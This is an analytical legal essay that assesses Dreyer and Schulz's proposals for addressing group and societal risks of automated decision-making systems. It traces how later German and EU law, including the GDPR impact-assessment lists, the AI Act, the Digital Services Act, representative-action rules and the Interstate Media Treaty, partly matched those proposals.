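Dreyer and Schulz end their study with proposals for addressing risks that individual rights don't cover. The proposals that use the GDPR would mostly change how companies plan their systems, while those from other areas of law would mostly apply once a system is running. Dreyer and Schulz present all of them as starting points for debate and say where they think each is weak. Several later EU and German laws resemble the proposals, but this doesn't show that lawmakers used the study, because politicians and lawyers were already discussing many of the ideas in 2018.

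### Doing more with the GDPR

Articles 40 and 41 of the GDPR let an industry write its own code of conduct. A trade association spells out the regulation's vague terms for its members, a supervisory authority approves the code, and an accredited body monitors compliance. Companies have a reason to sign up because authorities consider adherence to a code when they set fines. A code for recruitment software could state how much a recruiter must do before a decision counts as human. It could also go beyond the GDPR and commit members to an outside evaluation of risks to society. Dreyer and Schulz liked that companies know their own systems, can change a code quickly and can apply it across borders. But they warned that self-regulation is often effective only if the state provides a framework.

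Companies have the least reason to make the commitments that would help groups most. German credit agencies adopted a code, but it dealt with how long they keep data. It let them store for three years the fact that an insolvent person had been released from remaining debts, although the public insolvency register deletes this after six months. On 7 December 2023, the day of its scoring judgment, the CJEU ruled in separate SCHUFA cases that a code cannot justify storage that the GDPR forbids.

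The proposal on impact assessments had more success. Dreyer and Schulz believed that companies had to carry out an assessment only for systems covered by Article 22, but Article 35 already covers some systems that leave the decision to a human. They suggested that authorities add decision support systems and systems with milder effects to the public list of processing that always requires an assessment. They described this list as optional, but Article 35(4) obliges authorities to publish one.

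The German authorities had a list of processing operations under Article 35(4) ready when the GDPR began to apply, little more than five weeks after HIIG announced the study. The version that LfD SH (2018), Schleswig-Holstein's supervisory authority, published is dated 25 May 2018. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state authorities, agreed on version 1.1 for the private sector that October. Its *Liste von Verarbeitungsvorgängen nach Art. 35 Abs. 4 DS-GVO* (2018) has 17 entries, several of which cover software that evaluates people without deciding about them.

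Entry 11 goes furthest, covering any use of artificial intelligence to evaluate personal aspects of someone or to steer a company's interaction with them. It applies even if the software does not decide alone and the effects are not serious. One example is a call centre that automatically analyses callers' moods. Entry 5 includes scoring by credit agencies, banks and insurers if they combine data from different sources on a large scale and use algorithms that the people concerned cannot follow. The results only have to be usable for a significant decision, so a score that a bank employee merely consults can qualify.

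A simple points system that uses only an applicant's own answers would probably fit neither entry. But the list is not exhaustive, so companies must check the risk of other processing themselves. The DSK expects an assessment in many cases where processing meets two of nine criteria, which include scoring and data about vulnerable people.

The DSK took these criteria from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities had adopted by October 2017, six months before the study appeared. Its list does not mention Dreyer and Schulz, and the German authorities probably reached this result without them. In June 2019, Dreyer and Schulz still wrote in Völkerrechtsblog that authorities "could" extend impact assessments in this way, and did not mention that the German authorities had partly done so. They had also left open whether a wider duty would be proportionate for small and medium-sized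 companies.

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, adds an assessment that expressly covers groups. Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to identify the people and groups a system is likely to affect, describe the specific harm it could do to them and plan how to respond if that harm occurs. They must also notify a supervisory authority of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer, such as the warehouse employer, would not have to carry out this assessment, although the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk.

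Nobody has to comply with Article 27 of the AI Act yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 27 is in Section 3. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

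### Public warnings and stricter national rules

Supervisory authorities see many complaints and systems, so they may notice patterns that no single person or company can see. Dreyer and Schulz wanted them to report such patterns as part of their task of informing the public, for example when a few algorithms increasingly dominate an area of life. Authorities willing to take on this role could do so without a new law. If a court did demand a legal basis, Dreyer and Schulz thought a member state could create one under Article 58(6).

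But the authorities would have to keep business secrets and respect the state's duty of neutrality. Dreyer and Schulz concluded that the authorities could therefore give only general assessments and could not name a company whose system broke no law. If five employers used the same recruitment software, an authority could not tell applicants which employers used it. Dreyer and Schulz also pointed out that data protection authorities have become specialists who represent one interest, so a wider debate about ADM systems needs representatives of other interests too.

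The GDPR also contains "opening clauses", which let member states add to its rules or depart from them. Germany could use one to stop people from consenting to automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Dreyer and Schulz admitted that this would not prevent discrimination through other characteristics that correlate with the sensitive ones. A ban could even leave a company with less data for finding such discrimination. The amended AI Act, by contrast, makes it easier to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

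Another opening clause would let Germany require every user of an ADM system to appoint a data protection officer. Germany's governments instead plan to abolish the existing national requirement. As Dreyer and Schulz acknowledged, the main objection to all such national rules is that they divide law that the GDPR was supposed to unify.

More fundamentally, Dreyer and Schulz questioned whether data protection law, which protects individuals, should increasingly protect the interests of the public as well. They thought that adding societal aims had already caused inconsistencies between the GDPR's rules and its purpose, and they feared overloading tools built for individuals. They called for a debate about where rules for societal aims belong.

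Dreyer and Schulz's best argument is that whether a human decision-maker really exercises judgment depends on more than Article 22. A bank employee who ignores a low score may be held responsible for the loss if the customer defaults, but if she follows the score, she can blame the software. Liability law can therefore make it rational for her to accept every recommendation, however carefully data protection law defines human involvement. This shows that changing the GDPR alone would not be enough, though not that data protection law should ignore groups.

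### Systems that can explain themselves

Outside data protection law, Dreyer and Schulz first considered a separate duty to make automated decisions explainable. A system that always gives the same output for the same input can in theory be programmed to explain its decisions, but the explanation would be mathematical. A credit model, for example, may combine hundreds of variables that correlate with default without showing that any of them causes it. Even the developer of a system that learns patterns for itself may be unable to predict its output for a given input.

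Dreyer and Schulz saw several ways to make automated decision-making systems easier to understand. A developer could disclose the goals set for the system and the structure of its training data, or build a simplified model of the system. "Explainability by design" would go further and build the means of explanation into the system. For example, the software might log every change it makes to itself or run regular tests that record its state. Researchers were also working on methods that explain each component of a system separately.

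With any of these methods, someone would still have to decide what counts as a good result. An inspector might compare invitation rates between groups, or check whether equally qualified people receive equal scores, and the two tests can give different answers. Dreyer and Schulz asked who should choose the measure and how different inspectors could apply it consistently. They thought the discussion was at an early stage.

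They also questioned whether the law should demand more from software than from people. A public authority must normally give reasons for a discretionary decision, but a private company may decide irrationally as long as it does not break anti-discrimination law. Human decision-makers also rely on habits and impressions that they cannot fully explain. This is a fair point about a single rejection, but it is less convincing for a system that applies one unexplained rule to thousands of people, because a recruiter's odd preference affects only the applications she reads.

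Mike (2026) considers explainable AI legally necessary if people are to contest decisions under Article 22(3), but insufficient without genuine human oversight, rights to challenge decisions and impact assessments. Like Dreyer and Schulz, Mike thinks explanations alone protect people poorly, but sees a stronger basis for explanations in existing law than they did.

The AI Act contains elements of both approaches. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. These duties will also apply to recruitment and credit scoring from December 2027. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person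 considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Unlike Article 22, Article 86 can apply even when software did not make the decision alone. If a recruiter used a ranking to reject the warehouse applicant, the applicant could ask how it had influenced the decision. This partly fills the gap that Dreyer and Schulz saw around decision support, but only for individuals.

It is less clear when she can do so. Article 86 is not in the chapter whose rules lawmakers postponed, so it appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But the right depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that the right does not apply to any system.

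### Outside experts

Dreyer and Schulz argued that transparency works better when the information goes to people who understand it and want to use it. They therefore proposed that independent experts inspect systems "in camera" (confidentially and under rules like those of a court). The experts could examine the data and the source code, or only internal documents such as the impact assessment. The law could expressly instruct them to look for harm to groups and society. Dreyer and Schulz considered it disproportionate to make companies publish all of this, because their competitive position may depend on it.

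Secrecy is also the proposal's main weakness, because campaign groups and journalists would learn about the results only indirectly. Dreyer and Schulz also feared that experts and supervisory authorities would check the same systems without a clear division of responsibilities.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022 on online services, gives researchers something similar. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national authority can obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, or to assess what the company does about those risks. The detailed procedure has been in force since 29 October 2025. A company can ask the authority to change a request that would endanger trade secrets, and researchers must show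 that they can keep data confidential. But they must publish their results free of charge, which reduces the problem that Dreyer and Schulz saw with secret inspections.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the clearest case of later law opening systems to outsiders for society's benefit, but it covers only very large platforms and search engines. A researcher cannot use it to inspect a credit agency's scoring model or an employer's recruitment software.

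Experts can also test a system without seeing inside it. In this "black box testing", a program sends it many artificial cases and infers its rules from the answers. For the warehouse software, a tester could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the length of the last job and measure the change in the score. The source code stays secret. Dreyer and Schulz noted that companies would have to provide an interface for such queries, that the method is hard to use at scale, and that someone would have to pay for the tests and take responsibility for them.

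Testing with artificial applications has another limit. In the example of the two districts, it could reveal that the software deducts 12 points for a short job, but not that this affects people in South much more, because that depends on who really applies. A tester would need data about the applicants as well as access to the software. Article 77 of the AI Act partly solves this by allowing public bodies that enforce fundamental rights to request a system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for a technical test. The article gives independent researchers no such right.

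### Suits by competitors and consumer associations

Dreyer and Schulz described competition law as a faster and more flexible counterpart to public enforcement. Competitors and consumer associations watch companies closely and can go to court without waiting for an authority. But any suit based on a breach of the GDPR would share the GDPR's focus on individuals. Claimants would also struggle to prove discrimination, since they usually see only individual cases, and a civil court would need experts to examine a complex system. If courts and supervisory authorities interpreted the same rule differently, the suits could weaken the authorities.

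Dreyer and Schulz were too confident in calling it unproblematic to treat a breach of data protection rules as unfair competition. The GDPR has its own system of remedies, which does not mention competitors, and German courts disagreed about whether competitors could sue. The question reached the CJEU after a pharmacist sued a rival who sold medicines through Amazon without obtaining customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. On 4 October 2024, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the court ruled that member states may allow competitors to bring such suits.

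The ruling helps least against the algorithm monoculture, because employers that use the same recruitment software have little reason to sue each other over it. A competitor that uses different software might sue, but it would still have to find out what the rival's system does.

Dreyer and Schulz thought that collective suits could give claimants a better overview, because an association would represent many people at once. German competition law did not provide for such suits in 2018. The EU adopted a directive on representative actions in 2020, which covers breaches of the GDPR and has applied since June 2023. Germany implemented it in October 2023 with a law that lets consumer associations demand compensation as well as an end to a practice.

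An association seeking compensation for consumers must plausibly explain that the case may concern at least 50 of them. That suits a case against a bank that has visibly treated many loan customers the same way, but an association that knows of only a few unexplained refusals may be unable to sue. The law also protects people as consumers, so it is poorly suited to rejected job applicants.

### Preserving diversity

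Only antitrust and media law directly address the diversity of systems, and Dreyer and Schulz expected little from antitrust law. It generally applies when a company dominates a market, but the market for ADM systems is hard to define. Vendors often sell general software that each customer adapts to its own purpose. Other companies develop systems only for their own use. Many of these systems may still rely on the same few outside software packages, but nobody has an overview of the packages in use, and the state would need companies to supply that information.

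Even if an authority found a supplier to be dominant, the remedies under antitrust law would be economic, such as forcing the company to give others access or, in extreme cases, breaking it up. Dreyer and Schulz called this approach weak and purely hypothetical. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 has since imposed special duties on very large platforms, but it covers services such as search engines and app stores, not recruitment or credit scoring software.

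Dreyer and Schulz considered media law suitable for protecting pluralism where algorithms select news and other content. Lawmakers could require platforms to ensure diversity or forbid them to discriminate between content providers. Schulz and Kevin Dankert had already studied such rules in 2016. Dreyer and Schulz predicted that these duties would concern the content people see and would not directly make the algorithms transparent.

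Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, goes somewhat further. It requires services such as search engines and social networks with more than a million monthly users in Germany to publish the main criteria they use to select and rank content, including understandable information about how their algorithms work. They may not systematically disadvantage journalistic content without an objective reason. The treaty requires some transparency about the process, but a general description would not let an expert test the system.

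### Publicity and follow-up work

The institutions behind the study did much to publicise it. HIIG called the GDPR an important but insufficient step, and the Hans-Bredow-Institut stressed that individual rights to information cannot uncover discrimination against whole groups. These notices announced the findings without testing them. The foundation released the German text under a licence that allows adaptation, and invited additions and criticism.

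The Bertelsmann Stiftung's own summary put more weight on some proposals than Dreyer and Schulz had. It singled out public warnings by authorities, reviews by outside experts and class actions under consumer law. It did not mention that German competition law lacked such class actions at the time, that authorities could not name companies acting lawfully, or that Dreyer and Schulz expected civil suits to miss specifically societal risks. These omissions made the proposals seem more ready for use than they were.

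The foundation kept working on the subject and in 2019 published the *Algo.Rules* with the think tank iRights.Lab. These nine principles for designing algorithmic systems include intelligibility, monitoring and a way to complain. According to the science news service idw, Ralph Müller-Eiselt, who had co-written the study's foreword, called for common European standards and better-equipped public administrations when he commented on another report about automated decisions. The principles and his comments fit the study's concerns, but they do not show that its legal analysis influenced the foundation's later work.

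Other countries were looking to the GDPR as a possible model. Dreyer and Schulz argued in Völkerrechtsblog that its focus on individuals limited its value as an international standard for protecting groups and society.
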